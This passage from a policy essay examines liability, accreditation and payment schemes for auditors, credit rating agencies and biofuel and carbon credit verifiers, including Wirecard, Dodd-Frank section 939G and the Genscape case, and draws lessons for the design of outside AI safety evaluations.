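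Inspection can also reduce the need for liability. In *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, Pritchard (2005) argued that less liability in some areas might give investors accounts at least as accurate at a lower cost, because reputation and regulation also discipline auditors. For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. That threat would matter even to an evaluator with little money to lose in a lawsuit.

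### Wirecard and the German cap

German law caps what a negligent auditor owes. In June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company audited by EY, announced that about €1.9 billion in trust accounts abroad probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency days later (Degen, 2026). While EY was auditing Wirecard, the cap for a listed client was €4 million per audit, about 0.2% of the missing money.

Besides protecting auditors, a cap on damages could reduce wasteful checking. Judges know that the accounts proved false, which makes any warning sign look more obvious than it was at the time. Auditors who expect to be judged in hindsight may spend more on checks than the checks are worth. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) modelled two remedies, a cap on damages and a rule that holds auditors liable only for gross negligence. AI evaluators would face the same bias, because a model's dangerous behaviour tends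 to look predictable once someone has found the prompt that produces it.

In 2021 Germany raised the liability cap for audits of listed companies to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence, but only for later audits. The Wirecard audits still fall under the old €4 million cap, which covers gross negligence too. Anyone who wants more than that for one of those audits must show that EY acted with intent, which in German law can include knowingly accepting that the accounts might be false.

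In 2023, the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The fine on the firm was trivial for a company of EY's size. The ban probably cost it more, and a ban works even against an auditor with no money.

Investors have had little success in court. In early 2025 a Bavarian court excluded the claims against EY from the test case meant to settle common questions for thousands of investors, according to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025). The question then went to the Federal Court of Justice. In November 2025 American investors dropped their proposed class action after telling the court there was no money to recover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery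 Money Fizzles Out* (2025). They had also dropped their claims against EY's German affiliate.

On 13 November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the shareholders' claims for damages rank behind those of Wirecard's ordinary creditors (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). Shareholders can therefore expect little or nothing from the company, which makes the auditor the most obvious remaining source of money.

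Wirecard's insolvency administrator has done better. He is seeking €1.5 billion from EY, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, but first needed access to EY's files. On 11 December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that auditors must let a company they audited inspect their files, a decision that SZA's *Federal Court of Justice rules on auditors' duty to inform* (2026) calls a landmark. The administrator won access to this main evidence about EY's work more than five years after the insolvency. An AI evaluator's contract could grant such access from the start, for example by requiring the evaluator to lodge its working papers with a regulator.

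Britain has no fixed cap on auditors' liability. The liquidators of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018, sued its auditor KPMG there for about £1.3 billion. The two sides settled in 2023 and kept the amount secret, so other auditors can only guess what the failure cost KPMG, as can anyone deciding how large an AI evaluator's bond should be.

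## Credit rating agencies that withheld ratings when made liable

Enron's bonds kept an investment-grade credit rating until four days before the company went bankrupt (Eckstein, 2017, *Skin in the Game for Credit Rating Agencies and Proxy Advisors*). A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D for default. Ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk". S&P, Moody's and Fitch hold about 95% of the market. Like auditors, they earn their fees from the party they examine. Until 2010, American law shielded them from most of the lawsuits that auditors faced, but Congress abruptly removed part of that protection that year.

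### Shopping for a rating

Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds, and S&P followed in 1974. They switched partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share reports without paying.

A high rating lowers the interest an issuer must offer. Before 2008, a bank packaging mortgages into securities could show the deal to several agencies, hear informally what rating each would give, and hire the most generous, a practice called rating shopping. Hill (2013), in *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform*, sets out the argument that the threat to hire another agency worked as a bribe. The threat was weaker for ordinary corporate bonds, because issuers usually buy two ratings and S&P and Moody's rate nearly all of these bonds. It was stronger for mortgage securities, where a few large banks brought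 the agencies a stream of deals. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, writes that few disinterested observers doubt that inflated ratings did much to worsen the 2008 financial crisis.

Fitch's growth let researchers test whether competition for issuers lowers the quality of ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) describes Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's study of 1995 to 2006, when Fitch was taking business from S&P and Moody's faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch gained more, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings of lower quality. Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profitability or to how hard its defaults were to predict, so competition itself is the most likely cause. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when it expects smaller future profits. Licensing more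 AI evaluators could therefore make evaluations worse if developers still choose among the evaluators.

Rating shopping can't explain every bad rating. Stories.Finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* points out that S&P kept its ratings of subprime mortgage securities too high from 2007 to 2009, when there were almost no new deals to win, and concludes that its analysts lacked skill. That conclusion is too strong, since an agency facing lawsuits also has reason not to admit its earlier ratings were wrong. But if lack of skill was even part of the problem, the threat of losses would have helped only if it led the agencies to hire or train better analysts.

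### Two legal shields

Coffee writes that the agencies had "virtual immunity from liability" before the crisis. The agencies argued that ratings were opinions on matters of public concern, protected by the First Amendment just as newspaper editorials are. Where courts agreed, investors had to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Most cases against the agencies ended before trial.

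The agencies' second protection was an exemption in the SEC's rules. Before selling securities to the public, an issuer files a registration statement with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an expert who certified part of that statement if the part was materially false. Investors don't have to prove intent or even carelessness, though the expert can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably. Auditors carry this liability for the accounts they certify. But the liability applies only to experts who agreed in writing to being named, and SEC Rule 436(g) let issuers quote ratings without that consent, so the agencies never became experts in the legal sense.

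### July 2010

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis, on 21 July 2010. Section 939G of the act, which cancelled Rule 436(g), took effect the next day. From then on, an issuer that quoted a rating in a registration statement generally needed the agency's consent, and an agency that consented took on section 11 liability.

S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, all refused, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The refusals hardly mattered for corporate bonds, because issuers could leave the ratings out. The law firm Paul Weiss advised clients that they could even mention some ratings without consent, if the mention fell under what the SEC called "issuer disclosure-related" information.

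Issuers of asset-backed securities could not avoid the problem this way. These securities pay investors from a pool of loans, such as car loans or credit card debts, and issuers often made a sale conditional on a minimum rating. Another SEC rule, Regulation AB, required them to disclose that rating in the prospectus, but the rating agencies now refused them permission to print it.

On Wednesday 21 July, Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, reportedly pulled a planned $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans, and at least one other issuer pulled a deal. On Thursday, Meredith Cross, who ran the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, announced in a *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) that relief was coming. Late that day the division sent Ford a "no-action" letter, in which the staff said that for six months they would not recommend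 enforcement against issuers of asset-backed securities who left out the required ratings. Ford then went ahead with its sale.

The six months were due to end on 24 January 2011. Two months before then, the agencies were still refusing, and the SEC's staff concluded that registered sales of asset-backed securities would stop without an extension. A second letter, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), extended the relief "pending further notice". The staff wanted time to finish the other rules the Act required and to consider how those rules should affect the disclosure of ratings. They also cited market uncertainty and the protection investors get from a registered sale.

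The relief was still in force many years after the emergency. In January 2022, Americans for Financial Reform (2022), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, and other signatories asked the SEC to rescind it, arguing that the staff had contradicted the plain words of section 939G. The SEC's published copy of the letter granting the relief has no notice of withdrawal.

The agencies' refusal made sense given their fees. A typical fee for rating a corporate bond is 0.04% or 0.05% of the amount borrowed. At that rate, an agency would earn about $500,000 for rating Ford's deal, while investors could in principle claim up to $1.08 billion, about 2,000 times as much. A defence of reasonable investigation would reduce the risk, but the agency would have to prove it in court after the securities had failed. Refusing cost the agencies almost nothing, because they went on rating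 the same securities for the same issuers, and the ratings were missing only from the one document that would have made the agencies liable.

Congress had let the agencies choose whether section 939G applied to them. They could all refuse without coordinating, because each faced the same choice and issuers had no alternative. The refusals immediately harmed the issuers, and the regulator then had to choose between enforcing the law and keeping a market open. A law that required AI developers to publish an outside evaluation, but made evaluators liable only if they consented to publication, would give the few existing evaluators the same veto. Lawmakers could avoid this by attaching liability to the evaluation itself.

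### Ratings after the reform

Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act did make the agencies liable for their own conduct. Section 933 allows investors to sue an agency for securities fraud if they plead facts showing that it "knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation". It also removed the agencies' safe harbour for forward-looking statements. Section 932 let the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings of those securities proved inaccurate. The agencies could not avoid these provisions by withholding consent.

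Dimitrov and colleagues tested two predictions about how liability affects ratings. The first is that penalties make agencies work harder, so ratings become more accurate. The second is that agencies protect themselves by lowering all their ratings, because investors sue over ratings that were too high but almost never over ratings that were too low. Investors would then learn less from a low rating.

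The researchers collected 26,625 rating announcements for bonds issued by non-financial American companies, 18,606 from before the Act (January 2006 to 21 July 2010) and 8,019 from after it (to May 2012). They estimated how a company's rating depended on its profit margin, debts, size and share-price risk, then checked whether companies with the same characteristics received different ratings after the Act.

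After the Act, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high, and the odds of a "false warning" (a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year) were 1.84 times as high. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades. A downgraded bond lost 1.02% of its price on average before the Act and 0.65% afterwards. The average fall in the company's shares shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, although that difference is less certain statistically. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

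The first two results depend heavily on the statistical controls. In the raw data, average ratings rose from just below investment grade to just above it, and false warnings became rarer, because companies' finances were recovering from the recession. The two results are also nearly the same result. Very few junk bonds default within a year, so nearly every junk rating counts as a false warning, and lower ratings almost automatically produce more of them. Stricter definitions of a false warning, such as counting only bonds rated B+ or lower that survived for two years, gave similar results.

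Comparing industries by Fitch's market share provides better evidence. Where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a junk rating more than doubled after the Act and the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. Elsewhere, rating levels did not change significantly. The drop in ratings therefore came where S&P and Moody's had the most future business to protect. If the new penalties had mainly corrected inflated ratings, the largest drop should have come where Fitch was strong, since Becker and Milbourn had found the most inflation there.

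Timing also supports a link to the Act. When Dimitrov and colleagues moved the starting date back to July 2009, when the bill's first version appeared, the Fitch pattern was much weaker. It grew stronger as the bill came closer to passing. They also found that ratings became harsher after the 2001 recession, without any comparable law, so some of the average change after 2010 may be ordinary caution. But the harshness after 2001 was unrelated to Fitch's share, and markets did not start to give downgrades less weight.

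Liability is mainly supposed to reduce the number of bonds that are rated investment grade and soon default. The data could not show this benefit because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, before or after the Act. The study also leaves out mortgage securities, where the disastrous ratings had been, because that market had changed too much after 2008 to allow a comparison. The study therefore shows that penalties can make examiners too harsh where they were already fairly accurate, but not whether penalties would have restrained rating agencies in 2006.

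Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act might explain why downgrades moved prices less. Section 939B ended an exemption that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies without making it public. *The Impact of the Dodd Frank Act on the Informational Content* proposes that agencies therefore had less private information and disagreed more with each other. The agencies said the change would make little difference to their access to such information, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). Less private information should also have weakened the reaction to upgrades. It didn't, but upgrades had never moved prices much.

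The Act also required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Such rules can force a regulated investor to sell after a downgrade to junk, so once fewer rules depend on ratings, a downgrade should move prices less even if the rating is as accurate as before. *The Game Changer* finds that after the reform, companies near the investment-grade line became less likely to seek a third rating, and third ratings affected borrowing costs much less. Both findings fit the change in rules, but that change doesn't easily explain why the rating agencies also lowered their ratings.

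Harsher ratings affected companies that had done nothing wrong. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that after the Act, low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment significantly more than similar unrated companies did, apparently to avoid another downgrade.

An AI evaluator that can lose money only by missing a danger would have the same reason to raise the alarm too often, if it feared lawsuits more than losing the client. Its overcaution would also be harder to detect, because investors can see that a warning was false when a junk bond pays back in full, but no one can see whether a model would have been safe if the developer holds it back.

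### When agencies did pay

S&P and Moody's eventually paid to settle claims over their pre-crisis ratings. In February 2015 S&P settled with the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion, and it paid another $125 million to California's public pension fund. In January 2017 Moody's settled with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District for about $864 million.

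The $1.5 billion S&P paid was roughly 30% of its parent company's 2014 revenue of about $5.05 billion. Moody's paid about 24% of its 2016 revenue of $3.6 billion. Both companies could afford it. Moody's settlement was about 12% of the roughly $7.5 billion it had taken in during the mortgage boom from 2004 to 2007, some ten years earlier. Damage to its reputation had not cost it much in the meantime, as its net income, $701 million in 2007, had recovered to $690 million by 2012.

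The governments accused the agencies of misleading investors about how they produced their ratings, not just of issuing wrong ones. S&P acknowledged in its settlement that its decisions about updating one rating model had depended partly on how the update would affect its business with issuers. Prosecutors could establish this from internal emails and memos, without proving what the correct rating would have been. For AI evaluators too, a false statement about their methods or independence would be a much clearer trigger for a penalty than a mistaken conclusion about a model.

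An Australian court went further and held an agency liable for a careless rating. In 2006 S&P gave its AAA rating to the Rembrandt notes, a complicated bet on corporate credit designed by the Dutch bank ABN Amro. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought notes through a financial adviser and lost about A$16 million, most of what they had invested. In November 2012 the Federal Court of Australia ruled in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. S&P had taken a crucial figure, the expected volatility of the underlying market, from ABN Amro without checking it properly. The court held S&P, the bank and the adviser liable, and an appeal court upheld the result in 2014.

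The councils had no contract with S&P, and the lack of one had defeated the lender in *Ultramares*. But only buyers of the notes could claim, and the size of the issue limited their losses, so S&P's liability was not indeterminate in the way Cardozo had feared. An evaluation of one AI system for one named customer could meet the same conditions. Even the councils' whole loss was well under 1% of a year's revenue at S&P's parent company, so the judgment mattered mainly as a precedent.

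### Paying agencies in the bonds they rate

Lawsuits punished the agencies only after long disputes about fault, many years after the ratings. In 2010 Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson proposed a penalty that doesn't require a court. An agency would be paid its fee in the debt it rates, released gradually as the debt matures. Eckstein uses their example to explain the idea.

Suppose an issuer owes an agency $500 and pays it in the issuer's own debt. A unit of that debt is worth $0.90 with an AAA rating and $0.80 with a BBB rating. If the agency awards AAA, it receives $500 ÷ 0.90, or about 556 units. If it awards BBB, it receives 625 units. If the debt deserves BBB but the agency awards AAA, its 556 units will be worth only about $444 once the market finds out, so the agency will have lost about $56 by overrating.

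Eckstein calls this $56 loss a steep cost, but it is small compared with the fee the agency could lose by rating honestly. If an honest BBB sends the issuer to a rival, the agency gets nothing, whereas a false AAA still brings in $444. In the incentive model, the exposure B is $56 and the lost business L can be as much as $500. To lose $500 by overrating, the agency would have to hold about $4,500 of the debt at the AAA price, nine times its fee. Even if the issuer defaults and repays nothing, an agency paid in debt loses no more than its fee.

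The scheme also rewards agencies for rating debt too low. An agency that gives BBB to debt that deserves AAA receives 625 units, which will be worth $562.50. Listokin and Taibleson answer that issuers would stop hiring an agency that consistently underrates them. That answer relies on the issuer's power to choose its rating agency, which caused the inflated ratings in the first place.

Coffee raised practical objections to paying rating agencies in the debt they rate. The arrangement fails if agencies can sell the debt at once, but if they can't, they may run short of cash. Moody's had operating expenses of $1.65 billion in 2012, most of which it had to pay in cash. An agency could also cancel its exposure by buying protection against default. And because agencies keep reviewing their ratings, an agency holding an issuer's debt would reduce the value of its own holding whenever it downgraded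 the issuer.

No one has tried the scheme. The GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, identified seven alternative ways to pay agencies, none of which was in use. Congress had considered having a public body assign agencies to mortgage and other structured securities, which would have stopped issuers from shopping for the first rating. The final Act required a study first, and the SEC had not set up such a system by April 2014.

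The scheme's reliance on a market price is a further problem for AI evaluations. The price converts the rating into a number of units, and it later shows whether the rating was right, often long before any default. Without a market, an agency could still check its rating by holding the debt to maturity and seeing whether the issuer repaid. So the scheme could work without a continuous price, but it would still need a publicly observable outcome that closely corresponds to what the examiner was predicting.

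Eckstein reaches a similar conclusion by comparing rating agencies with proxy advisers, firms that advise large investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. He argues that a financial stake is most useful when clients can't observe a firm's effort but can measure its results. Rating agencies meet both conditions, because their ratings can be checked against actual defaults. Proxy advisers meet only the first, because experts disagree about what good advice is and nobody can isolate its effect on a company's value. AI evaluators are closer to proxy advisers, because their work is hard to observe and a year without a disaster is weak evidence that an evaluation was sound.

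Shares in the developer would be a poor substitute for rated debt. Their price depends far more on sales, competitors and interest rates than on the accuracy of one safety evaluation, and an evaluator that owned them would gain from a quick release and lose from reporting a flaw. Eckstein also describes a proposal by John Patrick Hunt that needs no market price. An agency would hand back its profits on a type of product if that type later performed badly, unless it had disclosed that its ratings were of low quality. This would be harder to apply to AI evaluations, because regulators can judge a type of bond from thousands of issues, while evaluators assess a few dozen frontier models a year and the failures that matter most are rare.

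In a closer equivalent, the client would hold back part of the fee for a year and pay it only if a second evaluator repeated the tests on the same version of the model and found no serious flaw that the first had missed. Payment would then depend on another examiner's judgment instead of a market price, so the developer could not be allowed to choose the second evaluator.

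## Auditors obliged to replace invalid biofuel and carbon credits

An American biofuel programme and the UN's carbon market both made auditors responsible for replacing credits they had wrongly approved, by buying valid credits and cancelling them. These are the closest precedents for a bonded AI evaluator. The auditor owes credits, which have a market price, so nobody has to prove in court how much harm its mistake caused.

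### Credits without fuel

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires companies that refine or import gasoline and diesel to account for a set amount of renewable fuel each year. Producers of biodiesel, ethanol and similar fuels create a credit, called a Renewable Identification Number (RIN), for each gallon. A refiner can buy the fuel with its credits or buy the credits alone. It complies by surrendering enough credits to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

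Refiners that buy only credits never see any fuel, so a dishonest producer can sell them credits for fuel it never made. Some registered biodiesel producers did this in frauds that culminated in 2011 and 2012. Because the programme was "buyer beware", refiners that had bought the fake credits in good faith had to replace them. They also faced more than $200 million in EPA fines, according to Argus Media.

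Refiners began inspecting producers themselves. Inspections took time and effort, so refiners bought mostly from large, well-known producers, and small ones struggled to sell their credits. In February 2013 the EPA proposed a voluntary Quality Assurance Program to restore confidence. Producers would hire independent auditors to check them under an EPA-approved plan. Refiners that bought the verified credits would have a defence against fines if the credits proved invalid. The final rule, EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014), set out two versions of the program for credits created up to the end of 2014.

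| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the producer | Continuous monitoring | Monitoring and document review every quarter |
| Who replaces an invalid credit if the producer does not | The auditor | The refiner that used it |
| Limit on replacement | 2% of the option A credits the auditor has verified | The refiner need not replace credits worth up to 2% of its yearly obligation |
| Reserve | Enough to replace credits up to the auditor's limit at once, and not under the auditor's sole control | None |

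The 2% cap did not apply if the invalid credits resulted from the auditor's error, negligence, fraud or collusion, or from its failure to carry out its plan fully. Under Option A, an auditor could therefore lose a small bond even if it was blameless, and it faced unlimited liability if it was at fault. The reserve covered only the bond, so for anything beyond that the EPA depended on the auditor's other assets.

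### Why option A ended

Four auditors pre-registered option A plans with the EPA, but only one used its plan. By February 2014, auditors had verified or were about to verify nearly 480 million credits, and less than 20% of them were under option A.

The EPA found that the reserve was a major barrier for many auditors. Many ordinary financial guarantees were unsuitable, and the rest were likely to be very expensive. An auditor could have stockpiled credits instead of cash, but one commenter warned that this might push up credit prices. Refiners told the EPA that option B was strict enough and that the added safety of option A was not worth its cost. Many small producers, whom the programme was supposed to help, feared they could not afford option A.

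Option A's cost reflected both the auditors' liability and the extra monitoring it required. But one option A auditor proposed that if a producer could not afford the full service, the same checks without the reserve should count as an option B audit, which suggests that the reserve alone was expensive enough to put clients off. The auditors' reluctance did not freeze the market the way the rating agencies' refusal did in 2010, because producers and refiners could use option B instead.

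The EPA ended option A for credits created after 31 December 2014 and kept a single programme much like option B. If a producer fails to replace an invalid credit, the refiner now has to. The EPA argued that refiners would watch auditors closely if their own money was at risk. Under option A they had little reason to, because the auditor bore the loss. The EPA added that refiners and auditors could still agree privately on who would pay. It says about 8% of all credits now go through an audit.

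### Genscape finds a fraud and approves the credits

The auditor that used option A was evidently Genscape, a Kentucky company that monitored energy facilities. In April 2013 it assured the EPA that it could replace any invalid credits because it had the backing of its parent, the British media group Daily Mail and General Trust, which had annual revenue of $2.5 billion. Genscape therefore looked able to cover its liabilities, unlike most AI evaluators.

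That year Gen-X Energy Group hired Genscape to audit its plant in Washington state and a subsidiary's plant in Georgia. According to the EPA's later decision against Genscape, an exhibit in *Genscape, Inc. v. EPA* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2019), Genscape noticed strange truck movements in Georgia in November 2013. It suspected that finished fuel was coming back to the plant as raw material, which would let the plant create new credits each time the same fuel passed through.

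Genscape's staff saw trucks take fuel to a nearby pawn shop and return without delivering it. They visited a supplier's two addresses and found no working business at either. A vehicle "aggressively followed" one of the staff. Genscape then opened a formal investigation, in which one supplier refused to take part. Genscape found that a buyer of the fuel and a supplier of the raw material shared a registered agent, a disbarred lawyer who had spent 78 months in prison for financial fraud. The plant had also recorded impossibly fast deliveries.

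In April 2014 Genscape notified Gen-X that credits from the previous November and December might be invalid, and sent its report to the EPA. Genscape told the plant to mark finished fuel with red dye, so that an inspector could recognise any that came back, but did not enforce the procedure. In May Genscape's field manager visited the plant, found it "in disarray" and recorded distrust of its managers. Gen-X's president swore in an affidavit that the company had followed the rules. On 29 September Genscape verified all of Gen-X's credits, including 71.4 million under option A.

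Fourteen months later the president pleaded guilty to fraudulently generating at least 72 million credits through the scheme Genscape had suspected. Genscape had also verified about 28 million invalid option A credits from another producer, Triton Energy. Together, the two cases involved roughly 99 million invalid credits. Fewer than 96 million credits had entered option A by February 2014, so even if that total later grew considerably, a large share of option A credits were probably fraudulent. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that nearly 339 million fraudulent credits have been documented since the Renewable Fuel Standard began.

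The risk of having to replace the credits did not make Genscape reject them, even though it had strong evidence of fraud. It could also have left them unverified when the final rule took effect, since the EPA did not require auditors to confirm their earlier informal approvals. The EPA's decision doesn't establish why Genscape verified them. Rejecting the credits would have upset a client and the refiners that had bought them. Genscape may also have expected the 2% cap to limit its liability to about 1.4 million credits, worth $800,000 at the average 2014 price of $0.56. Without the cap, it risked nearly 50 times as much.

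The EPA also missed its chance to stop the approval. It had Genscape's report from April 2014, yet in September it approved Genscape's audit plan and told the company it could verify the earlier credits if it judged them valid. It acted against Genscape only after prosecutors had obtained guilty pleas.

### What Genscape had to pay

In January 2017 the EPA announced that it intended to make Genscape replace the credits. Genscape surrendered 2% of them that April, under protest. In May 2019 the EPA ordered it to replace the remaining 69,168,201 within 60 days and revoked its registration as an auditor.

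Genscape argued that its decision to verify the credits had been reasonable and that the EPA expected it to be infallible. It also argued that the 2% cap should apply because it was a victim of the fraud. The EPA replied that reasonableness was no defence against a breach of the programme's rules. Genscape had failed to carry out checks in its own plan, such as confirming where the plant's raw material came from, and that failure alone was enough to lift the cap. The EPA also found Genscape negligent, because no reasonable auditor would have verified the credits given the evidence it had. It rejected the claim that Genscape was a victim because Genscape itself had documented the scheme.

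Genscape compared its work to the PCAOB's standards for accountants, under which an auditor does not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. The EPA pointed out that Genscape had left out the next sentence, which warns auditors against accepting weak evidence because they believe the managers are honest. Genscape had counted the cooperation of Gen-X's president and the good reputation of its lawyers in the company's favour.

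Genscape also demanded a full hearing and took the EPA to court, but the two sides settled before the court ruled. Under the EPA's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Genscape admitted no fault and agreed to surrender 24 million credits over four years, in addition to the 1.4 million it had already given up. It has since stopped auditing renewable fuel.

Together, these payments replace about 36% of the 70.6 million invalid credits that refiners had used. The refiners did not have to replace the other 45 million, because option A had put that duty on the auditor, and Gen-X had ignored the EPA's demand. Apparently nobody replaced them, so the programme counted 45 million gallons of renewable fuel that never existed or had already been counted.

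Replacement in kind also exposed Genscape to changes in the price of credits. At the 2014 average price, 69 million credits would have cost about $39 million. In January 2017, when the price was near $1, DTN's *RIN Auditor Hit* (2017) put Genscape's loss at about $68 million. An auditor can't know in advance how much replacing credits will cost. A cash bond would fix the amount, but it might not buy enough credits to replace the invalid ones.

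A rich parent's backing did matter. Daily Mail and General Trust had sold Genscape before the settlement, but it had promised the buyer to cover losses from the case. An auditor without a parent company might have gone bankrupt. Even so, the last replacement credits were not due until about May 2026, more than 11 years after Genscape verified the invalid ones.

### The UN carbon market

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, projects that cut emissions in developing countries could earn credits, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. Industrialised countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own targets. Project developers hired private verifiers, who assessed each project before it was registered and later checked how much it had reduced emissions. An Executive Board accredited the verifiers and could suspend them.

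The mechanism's rules also required a verifier to replace excess credits if a review found "significant deficiencies" in its report that had led to the project receiving too many. The verifier had to acquire and surrender the same number of credits within 30 days. The rule did not define a significant deficiency.

The Board instead punished verifiers by suspending them. It suspended Det Norske Veritas, one of the largest, in November 2008, SGS in September 2009, and TÜV SÜD and the Korea Energy Management Corporation in March 2010. Its concerns included the verifiers' internal checks and the qualifications of their staff. Det Norske Veritas and SGS got their accreditation back within a few months. The Board could suspend a verifier for faults in how it worked without calculating how many credits it had wrongly approved.

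In 2010 the Board drafted a procedure for enforcing replacement that would have made verifiers liable for excess credits regardless of their intent or degree of negligence. Their association, the DOE/AIE Coordination Forum (2010), objected that a verifier could do everything right and still owe credits because a developer or a government had given it false information.

The forum argued that insurers would find such open-ended liability very hard to cover. Verifiers might have to insure each project separately, if they could get insurance at all, and would probably avoid complex projects and risky clients. Carbon projects were a small part of most verifiers' business, and the fees were far too low to justify the risk. Some verifiers would leave the market and the rest would be choosier, which would hurt the poorest countries most. Even a verifier cleared by a review would have to pay for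 it, and the forum warned that this cost alone could drive some out of business.

The forum also expected developers to cheat more, because a developer that misled its verifier would keep its credits while the verifier paid to replace them. In both markets, placing the whole loss on the auditor gave someone else less reason to be careful. Under option A, refiners no longer needed to check the biofuel credits they bought.

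These predictions came from companies that wanted a lighter rule. The companies also proposed defining negligence as "wilful neglect or misconduct", which would have excused ordinary carelessness. But the concern about insurance was plausible, since the draft gave a verifier no way to avoid liability by working carefully. As a compromise, the forum suggested that each verifier insure itself for a set percentage of the credits it had approved and owe nothing beyond that amount. A levy on all new credits would fund a common reserve to cover the rest. That would have avoided the shortfall in the Genscape case, but honest developers would have paid for the verifiers' largest mistakes.

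The Board's next version was much closer to what verifiers wanted. The UN climate body's *Recommendation of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (UNFCCC, 2012) would make verifiers liable only for fraud and professional negligence, judged by the standard of an ordinarily careful auditor. A verifier at fault would normally have 90 days to replace the excess credits, and the Board would suspend it if it didn't. Nobody could challenge a report that was more than three years old or from before 2013.

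The procedure would have let rival verifiers report errors they came across in earlier work. Outsiders could also have reported errors, but they would have had to deposit $10,000, refundable only if the Board opened a review. A verifier could have reported itself, but if it admitted negligence, it would still have had to replace every excess credit. Self-reporting would have saved it little more than the cost of a review, so it would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

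Governments received the recommendation at their Doha meeting in late 2012 and were still debating the issue more than a year later. UNFCCC's *Possible changes to the modalities and procedures for the clean development mechanism* (2014) listed verifiers' liability among the rules governments might revise. Carbon Market Watch (2014), a campaign group, asked for liability rules and for a UN body to assign and pay the verifiers. It was still asking for the liability rules in 2016.

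Verifiers were probably never made to replace credits. The forum knew of no case by October 2010, and later efforts to agree on a procedure suggest the original rule remained unused. The mechanism is now closing. According to UNFCCC's *Clean Development Mechanism (CDM)*, the mechanism's registry stops all transactions on 31 December 2026, after which verifiers will be unable to surrender replacement credits there.

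### A loss that can be counted

The EPA counted the invalid credits that refiners had used and ordered Genscape to replace them, without having to work out how much damage Gen-X's fraud had done to the climate or to honest producers. Investors suing an accountant, by contrast, have to show how much of their loss came from the false accounts.

Carbon credits are harder to count than biofuel credits. A biofuel credit is invalid if the fuel behind it never existed or already had a credit, and investigators can check both from deliveries and records. The number of carbon credits a project deserves depends on how much it would have emitted without the scheme, which nobody can observe. This may be one reason the Board found it easier to suspend verifiers than to make them replace credits.

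Even an exact count of invalid credits does not settle whether the auditor was at fault. Genscape and the EPA disputed for years whether Genscape had been careless and whether the cap applied. They agreed on about a third of the amount the EPA had ordered, although the number of invalid credits had hardly changed.

A wrong statement about an AI model's safety can't be counted in units and replaced the way invalid credits can. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the mistake may cause no harm or many deaths, and the evaluator can't buy a replacement for what is lost. It could repeat the evaluation at its own expense, but it would then risk only about the fee for one evaluation, however dangerous its mistake. A law could instead set a fixed penalty for each serious flaw that an evaluator missed. Legislators would have to choose the amount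 without a market price to guide them, and someone would still have to decide what counts as one flaw.

Replacement in kind works better for work an evaluator promised but didn't do than for a wrong conclusion. If an evaluator reported 10,000 test runs but had carried out only 6,000, it could owe the other 4,000. The EPA's simplest case against Genscape was likewise that the company had skipped checks its own plan required. An evaluator could respond by promising very little, so a regulator would have to approve the plan before the work began, as the EPA did with its auditors' plans.

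## The Gujarat experiment with the pay of pollution auditors

A regulator can measure a factory's pollution again a few days after an audit, so it can catch an inaccurate auditor without waiting for harm or a lawsuit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used repeat measurements this way in a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and in the second year they paid accurate auditors more. They knew of no earlier reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

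### Readings just below the limit

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure air and water pollution.

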